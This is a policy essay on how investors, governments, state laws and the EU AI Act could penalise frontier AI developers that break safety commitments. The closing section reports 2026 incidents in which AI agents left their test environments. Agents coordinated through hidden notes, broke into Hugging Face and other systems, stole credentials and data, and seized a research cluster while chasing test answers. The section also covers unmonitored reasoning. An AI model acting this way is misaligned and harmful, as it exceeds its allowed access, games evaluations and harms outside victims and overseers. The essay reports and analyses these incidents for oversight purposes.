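Many critics expect investors to make developers less careful. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its success depends on having the best models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mills notes the critics' concern that shareholders who want the company to beat its rivals will make this problem worse. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as confirming that Anthropic will not slow down alone, though it will accept outside evaluators.

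Mowshowitz also reports that prediction markets cut their estimate of Anthropic's value by about 4% after its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slower than before. Mowshowitz thinks the fall would have been larger if traders had not already known that Anthropic's models had lost ground to rivals. This is only a small piece of evidence, but if investors mark down a company that is still growing this fast, its managers will probably expect them to react badly to a voluntary pause.

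The argument for listing AI developers on a stock exchange is that it makes secrets harder to keep. A listed company has to report regularly under threat of lawsuits, and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have a reason to look for breaches the company has hidden. Some shareholders might also have financial reasons to care about harm to the public. A pension fund that owns a small part of almost every company, for example, would lose far more from a catastrophe than it could gain from one developer's early release.

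Investor pressure could plausibly deter some breaches and encourage others. Investors have good reason to punish a developer for lying about a test, because the lie makes the company's other statements less credible. They have much less reason to punish a developer that openly lowers its standards to keep up with competitors, and they may reward it. A penalty for lowering standards would have to come from someone who does not profit from the model's release.

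## Government access, purchasing and statutory penalties

A government does not usually lose money when a model stays off the market, so it can be stricter than an investor. It can stop buying from a company, end joint security work or ban the company's exports without a new law. Other penalties depend on statutes that set out a developer's duties and the fines for breaching them. In 2026 the American government used its discretionary powers against leading developers three times, and each time it began with a severe measure. The fines in state laws, by contrast, are too small to outweigh the profit from an early release.

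### Early access for the government

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their strongest models before release. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rejects "overly burdensome regulation". According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, officials had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models it covered, using classified tests of hacking ability. Developers could then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it.

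*President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a briefing by the law firm Taft, quotes a clause stating that the order does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". PPC Land notes that in January 2025 Trump revoked a similar but compulsory Biden-era requirement.

The order covers models based on what they can do, regardless of whether their developers have kept their commitments. That makes sense for finding dangerous models, but it gives developers no extra reason to honour those commitments.

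Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release details. The tests may need to be secret, since a published test of hacking skill could help attackers. Keeping the consequences of refusing to cooperate secret is much harder to justify, because a penalty cannot deter developers who don't know about it.

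### Three severe first steps

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a more restricted version of the same model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. The company presumably did so because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

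The stated reason for the export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was national security, not a broken commitment. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that exporting the models no longer required a licence. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) calls this the end of an 18-day standoff. Access began to return on 1 July.

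Anthropic had to make new commitments to get the export restrictions on its models lifted. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the company agreed to security measures. Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). However, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

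Next, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted (Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)). It released GPT-5.6 more widely in July. The administration's request came before the release, so it cannot have been a penalty for how OpenAI released the model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the supposedly voluntary order had turned out to be an involuntary licensing system, with Fable and GPT-5.6 as its first two cases.

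The Pentagon had earlier labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for a different reason, the company's limits on military use. Procurement law created that label for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. The Pentagon argued that a contractor should not decide which lawful uses the armed forces may make of its tools. That is a reasonable argument for choosing another supplier, but a much weaker one for calling the company a security risk. Anthropic's legal challenge nevertheless failed before an appeals panel in September.

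| | Pentagon label | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | Anthropic's limits on military use | National security | Government request before release |
| Response to a broken safety commitment? | No, Anthropic had kept its limits | None cited | None cited |
| First measure | Exclusion from military supply | Ban on access by foreign nationals | Release to vetted organisations only |
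| How it ended | In the courts in September | Lifted after 18 days | Wider release in July |

### What sudden restrictions can and cannot do

The June ban took effect faster than any other sanction on an AI developer so far. Anthropic switched off both models on the day it announced the order, whereas the Peach Bottom nuclear plant ran for more than two years after the industry's first warning. If Fable 5 had been about to help somebody build a weapon, the ban, unlike a fine, would have come in time to stop any attempts that had not yet succeeded.

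The ban was also fairly easy to reverse, because Anthropic kept the model on computers it controlled and could switch access back on. That is an advantage over expelling a company or destroying a product. But nobody compensates a developer for business lost in the meantime. If a model earned $20 million a day, 18 days offline would cost $360 million, which is 360 times the maximum fine under California's AI safety law. Customers who had built products on the model would also lose money, even though they had broken no promise.

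If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5, the same order would have achieved very little, so even a sanction this fast cannot replace a decision made before an open release.

Critics mostly objected to how officials chose their target. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules, and Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban chaotic. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the June order fits a style of government based on broad executive discretion. An essay in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were not seriously frightened by Fable and wanted to hurt a company that had defied the Pentagon.

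There is no proof of that motive, and the government may have had classified evidence of a real danger. The suspicion still matters because the government gave so few reasons that outsiders cannot tell whether it acted for safety or for politics. Developers may conclude that they need good relations with the administration more than good safety tests.

A penalty that also falls on compliant developers weakens deterrence, as a false finding of a breach does. Suppose a forced withdrawal costs $400 million and happens to 30% of developers that break their commitments and 25% of those that keep them. The expected loss is $120 million for a developer that breaks its commitments and $100 million for one that keeps them, so the penalty deters only breaches worth less than $20 million. If officials penalised both groups equally often, even a ruinous penalty would not deter breaches.

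In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A published rule would tie penalties more closely to developers' conduct, and a right to a prompt hearing would shorten any mistaken ban.

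### Purchasing as a milder sanction

Ordinary American purchasing rules offer a more gradual procedure than a supply-chain label. An agency that has doubts about a contractor can suspend it during an investigation, normally for no more than a year unless legal proceedings begin. It can then debar the company from new federal contracts, generally for up to three years. The length must match the seriousness of the cause, and the contractor can contest the decision and cite the problems it has fixed. Officials may exclude a company only to protect the government, not as punishment.

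An agency could write a developer's own safety framework into its contracts. A missing test report would then be a breach of contract. The agency could demand a correction within days, pause new orders if none came, and begin a suspension if the company still refused. Each step would leave a record that a court could examine. Under the Pentagon's label, by contrast, Anthropic had no comparable steps for restoring its position and could only change its policy or win in court.

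A purchasing sanction has limited force against a developer that earns nearly all its money outside government. A frontier company with many millions of private customers could give up federal contracts rather than delay its best model. The sanction would hurt most if a company had built its business around government work, or if other customers treated a federal suspension as a warning.

Governments can also need developers more than developers need them. PPC Land reports that on 1 June the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to its Mythos model, after months of concern in Brussels and Washington about what the model could do. Officials who depend on a company's cooperation to study its model will hesitate to cut ties over a late report. In any case, they should not stop testing a careless developer's models as a punishment, because those models most need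 testing, and withdrawing contracts and publicity is a better penalty.

### Fines in California, New York and Europe

Statutes are more predictable than discretionary decisions because a developer can read in advance what it has to do. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish information about risks when they release a new frontier model, and report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while letting public bodies check what they say. One aim is to produce evidence for later, possibly stricter laws.

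A company that violates SB 53 can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only California's attorney general can sue to collect. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state legislature originally approved caps of $10 million and $30 million, along with a ban on releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated the lower fines, and the final law omits the ban.

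The European Union's AI Act covers developers that sell general-purpose models in Europe. It allows the European Commission to fine them up to 3% of their annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers apply from August 2026.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
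| Highest fine rises with repetition? | No | Yes | No |
| Fine varies with seriousness? | Yes | Below the ceiling | Yes, and with duration |
| Power to take a model off the market? | No | No | Yes |
| Approval needed before release? | No | No | No |

New York's schedule comes closest to Ostrom's idea of penalties that rise with repetition, but the increase is too small to matter for a major release. A developer that gained $200 million from breaking the rules would have to pay the maximum fine 68 times under New York's schedule, or 201 times under SB 53, for its fines to exceed the gain.

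Both state laws could deter breaches that gain a company little, such as leaving a section out of a report to save staff time. SB 53 is meant mainly to produce information, so modest fines may be enough to enforce much of what it requires. They are clearly not enough when the missing information would have forced a company to delay its best model.

The European ceiling is much higher. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, so the expected fine would exceed a gain of $200 million if the chance of paying the maximum were above about 13%. The ceiling also rises with turnover, while a fixed $1 million matters less as a company grows. The Commission must keep its fines proportionate, so a company would probably expect much less than the maximum for a first or minor offence.

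### Europe's enforcement pyramid

The EU AI Act also provides steps short of a fine. The Commission's AI Office can begin with an informal but structured dialogue, then formally demand documents. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and the developer must give them access. The Commission can then ask the developer to comply with its duties or reduce a systemic risk, meaning one large enough to affect the whole European market or public safety. The most severe of these steps is to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

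A developer may also offer commitments during the dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding, which attaches a penalty to a promise that was voluntary. When it sets a fine, the Commission must consider these commitments and any the developer has made under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

The Commission can fine a company for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a demand for information, which reduces the incentive to hide breaches. However, the maximum fine for concealment is the same as for the underlying breach. The Dutch commons of Raalterwoold punished concealment more heavily than the breach itself.

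The European Commission can prevent harm by withdrawing a model from the market only if it is warned early enough. It could act on a dangerous test result before anyone was hurt, which makes this power far more useful than liability after an accident. However, the Commission does not approve models before release, and the AI Act largely applies to models on the European market, not to a developer's internal experiments abroad.

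Early warning also depends on what companies have to report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the reporting duty depends on one uncertain definition, and that OpenAI may have left an incident in May 2026 unreported partly for that reason. LawAI favours reading the duty according to its purpose and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily. A regulator could create one such incentive by reserving its heavier fines for unreported incidents, as long as companies could tell which incidents they had to report.

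### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

SB 53 has already produced a good test of whether a fine can enforce a developer's own promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had caught xAI's missed deadline, accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity risk. In September the group made a second, simpler set of allegations.

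Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, commits the company to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each kind, OpenAI would place the model in one of three tiers, each calling for different precautions. The reports that accompanied the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September did not mention the tiers.

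OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models under its older Preparedness Framework, and it said the newer document explains how its practices meet particular legal requirements. Under the older framework, it gave Astra the highest cybersecurity rating, Critical. OpenAI was evidently testing its models and was willing to publish an alarming result.

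The Midas Project replies that the older framework has no category for loss of control, meaning an AI system that escapes human direction. Testing under that framework therefore cannot satisfy a commitment that appears only in the newer one. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers internally and left them out of its reports, in which case the dispute would be about publication. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, so OpenAI would also have to explain why it published no summary of the tiers.

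On the public evidence, the Midas Project has the better argument. The framework is specific, the law makes it binding, and anyone can check the reports for the tiers. Whether OpenAI violated SB 53 is a legal question that only the attorney general can take to court, and the internal records would matter a great deal.

It is also unclear how many violations there would be. Counting one per release gives three violations and a maximum penalty of $3 million, while counting one per missing tier gives twelve and a maximum of $12 million. Either amount would be reasonable if the company had merely failed to copy a table into a report. But if it had never assessed loss of control, it might have missed a tier that required stronger precautions and a delayed release. That would be a precursor breach, and $12 million is only 6% of a $200 million gain.

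The same facts would also cause a problem under New York's schedule. The three releases came out within about three months, and most lawsuits take far longer. If a violation counts as a repeat only after a court has ruled on the first, a developer could commit several and be penalized at the lowest rate for each. A regulator that wants penalties to rise with repetition needs a way to record a first breach within weeks, even if a court decides the amount later.

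Companies can also avoid penalties under SB 53 by promising less. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune. OpenAI could remove the tiers from its framework, publish the new version with its reasons, and face no penalty for not applying them to future models. A vague framework would be safer for a developer in court than a precise one, although the precise one is more useful to everyone else. Minimum standards in the law would reduce this advantage.

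Weeks before the September allegations, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, Fortune (2026) reported. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company originally opposed the law but later backed stronger versions in New York and Illinois. OpenAI calls this strategy "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard. A company can consistently want stricter rules while disputing what the current ones mean, but stricter rules would achieve little if nobody enforced the promises that companies had already made.

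### Anthropic's proposed penalties

In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed something close to a full system of graduated sanctions. Developers would face fines for skipping a required evaluation, failing to publish a safety framework or failing to report an incident, and the fines would rise with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue. Developers would also have to certify each year that they had followed their frameworks, and would pay a penalty for a materially false certificate. Qualified outside evaluators would review each company's assessment of its risks.

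For more serious cases, Anthropic offered lawmakers a choice of powers. An agency could fine a company for releasing a model with inadequate safeguards, or forbid it to release further models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use. The ban on further releases is the most promising of these because it takes away the time a developer usually gains from a breach.

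Anthropic also suggested limits that would have ruled out much of what happened to Fable 5. The agency might have to go to court, with emergency orders that lapse unless a judge upholds them. It could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and would have to treat equally capable models alike. These limits would make penalties more predictable, but they would also prevent the agency from acting on its own judgment when the outside evaluator had missed a danger.

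The proposal would require developers to follow their frameworks, but its list of failures that lead to escalating fines does not include breaching a framework. The annual certificate partly closes this gap, since a company could hardly hide a serious breach without making a false statement. But a developer that openly admitted the breach might escape the escalating fines. SB 53 is clearer on this point because it penalises the breach itself.

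### Amodei's plan and Sacks's objection

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June that AI needed an agency like the one that certifies aircraft. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and control over the pace of frontier development. Amodei rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might take the lead.

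The plan would let the government block a model's training as well as its release. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that a qualified agency could use a defined administrative process to stop a model whose abilities had crossed a threshold without matching safeguards. Parekh compares this to a licence to train. It would be a form of prior approval for work inside the company, which none of the three existing laws requires.

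Blocking powers fill the largest gap in graduated sanctions because they can prevent a first serious breach even when the developer expects to profit from it. Using them requires someone who can see what the developer is doing. Amodei's inside evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, and Parekh likens them to the examiners who work in large banks. If they could report a skipped test within days, an agency could delay the next stage of training until the test was done and would seldom need to impose a fine.

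Anthropic's plans illustrate why a voluntary waiting period is weaker than a legal one. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model helps to build its successor, but that his company is adopting a wait of only 14 days. Anthropic may lengthen the wait later, and it has separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. A legal waiting period would put each company at less of a disadvantage, because its American competitors would have to wait too.

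Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, note that leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, and that two months later there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. OpenAI's leaders published a parallel appeal for shared limits on the same day as Amodei's essay. Parekh points out that OpenAI's appeal named no government role or means of enforcement.

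David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if those labs sell a single family of models, and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. In September, he had told CBS News that safety was up to the developers and that public fear of AI was becoming a panic (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

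Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 40%. Anthropic's June proposal addresses this by covering only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. At the same compliance cost, a company just above the revenue threshold would spend at most 4% of its revenue. Most businesses that adapt a small model for their own use would have no compliance costs under the proposal.

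Exempting small companies does not entirely remove the risk of capture. The largest developers employ most of the experts who would advise an agency on thresholds, and they could press for tests that suit their own models. Rotating evaluators, publishing the reasons for each decision and letting smaller companies appeal would help. Leaving safety to the developers is not a convincing alternative, because the administration that Sacks advises did not do so itself. In June it blocked two models without published rules from which companies of any size could learn how to avoid the same treatment.

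As training becomes cheaper, a company exempted because it falls below the financial thresholds could build a model as dangerous as those that prompted the law. VandeHei and Allen write that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, particularly those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Anthropic suggests eventually replacing the threshold for computing power with one based on what models can do. That would close much of the gap, but it would also bring more small developers under the rules, which would strengthen Sacks's objection.

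## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents left their test environments

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a security test and into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Nine days later Anthropic reported that its models had entered the systems of three other organisations. These were near misses, in that the damage was limited but the same abilities could have caused far more. Critics, litigants, the White House and a federal regulator responded within three months, so the incidents are the best opportunity yet to observe several sanctions applied to the same events.

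### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. It had switched off safeguards it uses in its public products, because they would have hidden what the models could do, and relied instead on isolating the test from the internet. A research model that the company never meant to release caused most of the trouble.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first signs appeared in May, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) began leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service during training. On 26 May, one of them used that service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at the time, but the people who later led the security response did not know about the notes. On 4 July, the agents' heavy activity knocked the service offline. Staff had rebuilt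 it by 8 July, and the agents reached the internet again that day.

Agents that could not solve their test questions then looked for answers on other companies' computers. On 11 July they entered Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers, obtained some private data and collected credentials. They also copied private test material into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) added in later updates that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. By 19 July they had administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

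The agents did all this for a trivial goal. Of the questions they discussed with one another, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most of the agents already had the right answer, and kept going because they wrongly assumed the test would also check how they had found it.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, though the software developer Simon Willison points out that it did not yet know which model was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, 54 days after an agent first reached the internet and eight days after agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many models in training, but did not do so in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

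Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the hack. Company emails reportedly showed executives calling for faster testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks. If the report is accurate, the failure resembles the one at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, where people on site saw the problem long before anyone with authority acted.

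### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped its cybersecurity tests that day and had found three incidents by the next day. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the internet connection open.

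In the incident that Anthropic considered most harmful, a model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed in about an hour, before the package registry's security system removed it. A third model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one, and stopped when it recognised the target was real.

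The earliest of these incidents dated from April. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. Also in August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported another incident, from a test in which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

The first three incidents involved six runs, about one in every 23,500 searched. A small trial would almost certainly miss a failure that rare, but developers run hundreds of thousands of tests.

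Anthropic initially called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It retreated from this view in a longer assessment, which The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also covers. Anthropic now thinks its models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and admits it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. The third model's decision to stop "may have been a lucky outcome", because the model usually kept attacking when researchers re-ran the episode. A regulator that had set a penalty based on Anthropic's initial July account would have underestimated the problem. This is a reason to record a breach quickly but wait until the investigation ends to judge how serious it was.

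### Whether either company broke a commitment

OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and promised in July to review it under its Preparedness Framework. In its August post, OpenAI did not name any commitment it had broken, and neither did Anthropic in its July and August posts.

This is partly because safety frameworks focus on releases. Since OpenAI never planned to release the research model, its framework required safeguards only if the model counted as Critical. The model arguably met that standard, because its agents found unknown flaws in several systems and combined them without human direction. OpenAI could answer that it ran the test to find out what its models could do.

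When the incidents happened, both companies were keeping their commitment to test their models for dangerous abilities. The White House and Seoul texts include much less about containing those tests. Leaving the monitors off was a precursor to serious harm, but it was a breach only if someone had promised to keep them on. Sanctions that depend on a broken promise may therefore not apply to one of the most serious near misses the industry has had. Developers could fix this by committing in their frameworks to contain and monitor tests, which an inspector could easily check.

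Whether OpenAI broke the law is a separate question, and the lawsuit described below disputes it directly.

### Criticism and a self-imposed pause

The first sanction was embarrassment. In late July, Fortune (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with the seven bullet points OpenAI had added to its own account, and described pressure from across the industry to say more. On 26 August OpenAI published a full technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published their own investigation the same day. Critics had again helped to get a document published, though they were not solely responsible, because OpenAI had already promised a report.

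Congress reacted within days, though its main proposal would have done little in this case. On 23 July two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the government orders it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill would require developers to report incidents only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face breach began in a structured test, so OpenAI might not have had to report it. The bill's draft was dated 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the breach.

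The largest cost so far is probably the one OpenAI imposed on itself by pausing reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on the latest models it intended to release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and has not said when it would have released the model without the pause. Even a few weeks' delay could easily cost a developer more than any fine under California's SB 53. Nobody could count on developers to pause voluntarily every time, but this case indicates how strong a sanction a compulsory delay would be.

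### The lawsuit

On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public-interest law group, sued OpenAI in a California state court. The group alleges that about 700 agents took part in the breach, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the group also alleges OpenAI knew its agents were out of control.

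The group's complaint relies on California's laws against computer intrusion and unfair business practices. The group argues that OpenAI disabled safeguards and then gave its agents tasks that they could not solve as intended. It says that it was itself harmed because it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a recent California law prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own. OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

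Knowledge may be the hardest point to prove. The complaint alleges that employees or officers caused the intrusion knowingly or "in willful blindness". The plaintiffs can point to the team that saw agents using the internet in May, but OpenAI can reply that nobody who approved the July tests understood what that team had seen. Such a defence would reward poor internal communication unless a rule treated ignored warnings as knowledge.

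The group wants an injunction forbidding OpenAI from accessing computers without permission or knowingly causing such access. Much of this is already illegal, so the injunction would matter mainly if there were a second incident, which would put OpenAI in contempt of court. A news search in early December 2026 found no ruling in the case.

### The September pact and the case for self-policing

On the day of the lawsuit, President Trump met the heads of leading AI companies at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, to give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems, to accept independent audits, and to have a board committee review progress. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding'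 Frontier AI Safety* mentions that the pact allows for later federal legislation.

The pact covers the summer's failures better than the 2023 promises did, because it deals with a company's internal controls as well as its releases. But it came with no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

Trump argued that frontier models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to inspect them, and that law enforcement agencies could catch people who misused them. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that safety and innovation do not conflict, because companies are developing technology for both. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the pact a start. The summer's events gave their position some support, since OpenAI and Anthropic found the causes of the incidents, published them and changed their systems before any authority told them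 to, while Congress had passed no relevant law. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the pact a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves questions open.

Critics reply that self-policing had just failed. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions. *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), an open letter from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about online content, called for supervision from outside the companies.

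The weakest argument for self-policing is that outsiders cannot inspect the models. METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's models within weeks, once the company allowed it. The obstacle was access, which a law could require. The signatories argue more convincingly that their own engineers can fix a problem fastest, but engineers can do that under outside supervision too.

By December the pact still had no means of enforcement. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others had also agreed to ten principles of responsible development, after a meeting in Scotland at the invitation of King Charles III.

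### The Federal Trade Commission

When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with wrongdoing, he left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The next day, 30 September, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. *FTC to investigate OpenAI, Anthropic for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) describes this as the first major American regulatory action after the incidents. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency had opened the inquiry in the summer, so it probably did not begin as a rebuke to the pact, despite the timing of the announcement.

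On 14 October the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms*, reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. Marketing matters because a developer that advertised careful testing while ignoring its own staff's warnings might have deceived the public. The agency also planned to make executives testify. A news search in early December found no reports of further action.

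The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It normally obtains an order requiring the company to make changes, and can seek fines if the company violates that order. Facebook agreed to such an order over privacy in 2011 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. The penalty was severe, but it came eight years after the order, and an AI developer could release dozens of models in that time.

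The FTC's usual procedure and the injunction sought in California would therefore both respond to a first offence mainly with an order, and reserve most of the punishment for a second. This works well if the first offence is an intrusion whose damage the victim can repair.

### Whether the response rose with seriousness

The two companies' incidents differed enough to show whether the sanctions distinguished between them.

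| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How the models got out | Broke through the isolation | Used a connection left open by mistake |
| Number of agents | Hundreds, cooperating | One at a time, in seven runs |
| Delay before the company noticed | Eight days after entering Hugging Face | About three months for the April incident, seven for January's |
| Did the victims notice first? | Yes | No, as far as Anthropic could learn |
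| Lawsuit by the law group | Yes | No |
| FTC demand for documents | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI faced the lawsuit and the heaviest criticism, which was proportionate to the extent that its incident was more alarming, because its agents defeated a barrier and organised themselves. The long delays at Anthropic attracted less attention, although an attacker that stays unnoticed for months could do more damage than one that a victim catches within days.

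The response also grew over time, from criticism to a lawsuit and then to compulsory demands. But nobody had planned this escalation, and each step came from a different actor. Public alarm had grown by late September, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and, as Lotz mentions, after reports of tens of thousands of other possible cases of misbehaving agents. This alarm seems to explain the timing at least as well as the seriousness of the original breach does, because the main facts of the breach had been public since August.

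Federal treatment of the two companies looks especially uneven given that in June officials forced two Anthropic models offline without citing any breach. The pact and the FTC's demands followed actual intrusions but did not restrict any model. A developer would find it hard to learn from the events of 2026 which conduct brings a severe penalty.

### Whether disclosure paid

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident a day after linking it to its agents, and Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents a week after finding them. The disclosures helped others, since OpenAI's led directly to Anthropic's search, and Anthropic urged other developers to search too. The two companies received little credit for disclosing. The FTC sent them its October demands, and a plaintiff can now quote OpenAI's own timeline against it.

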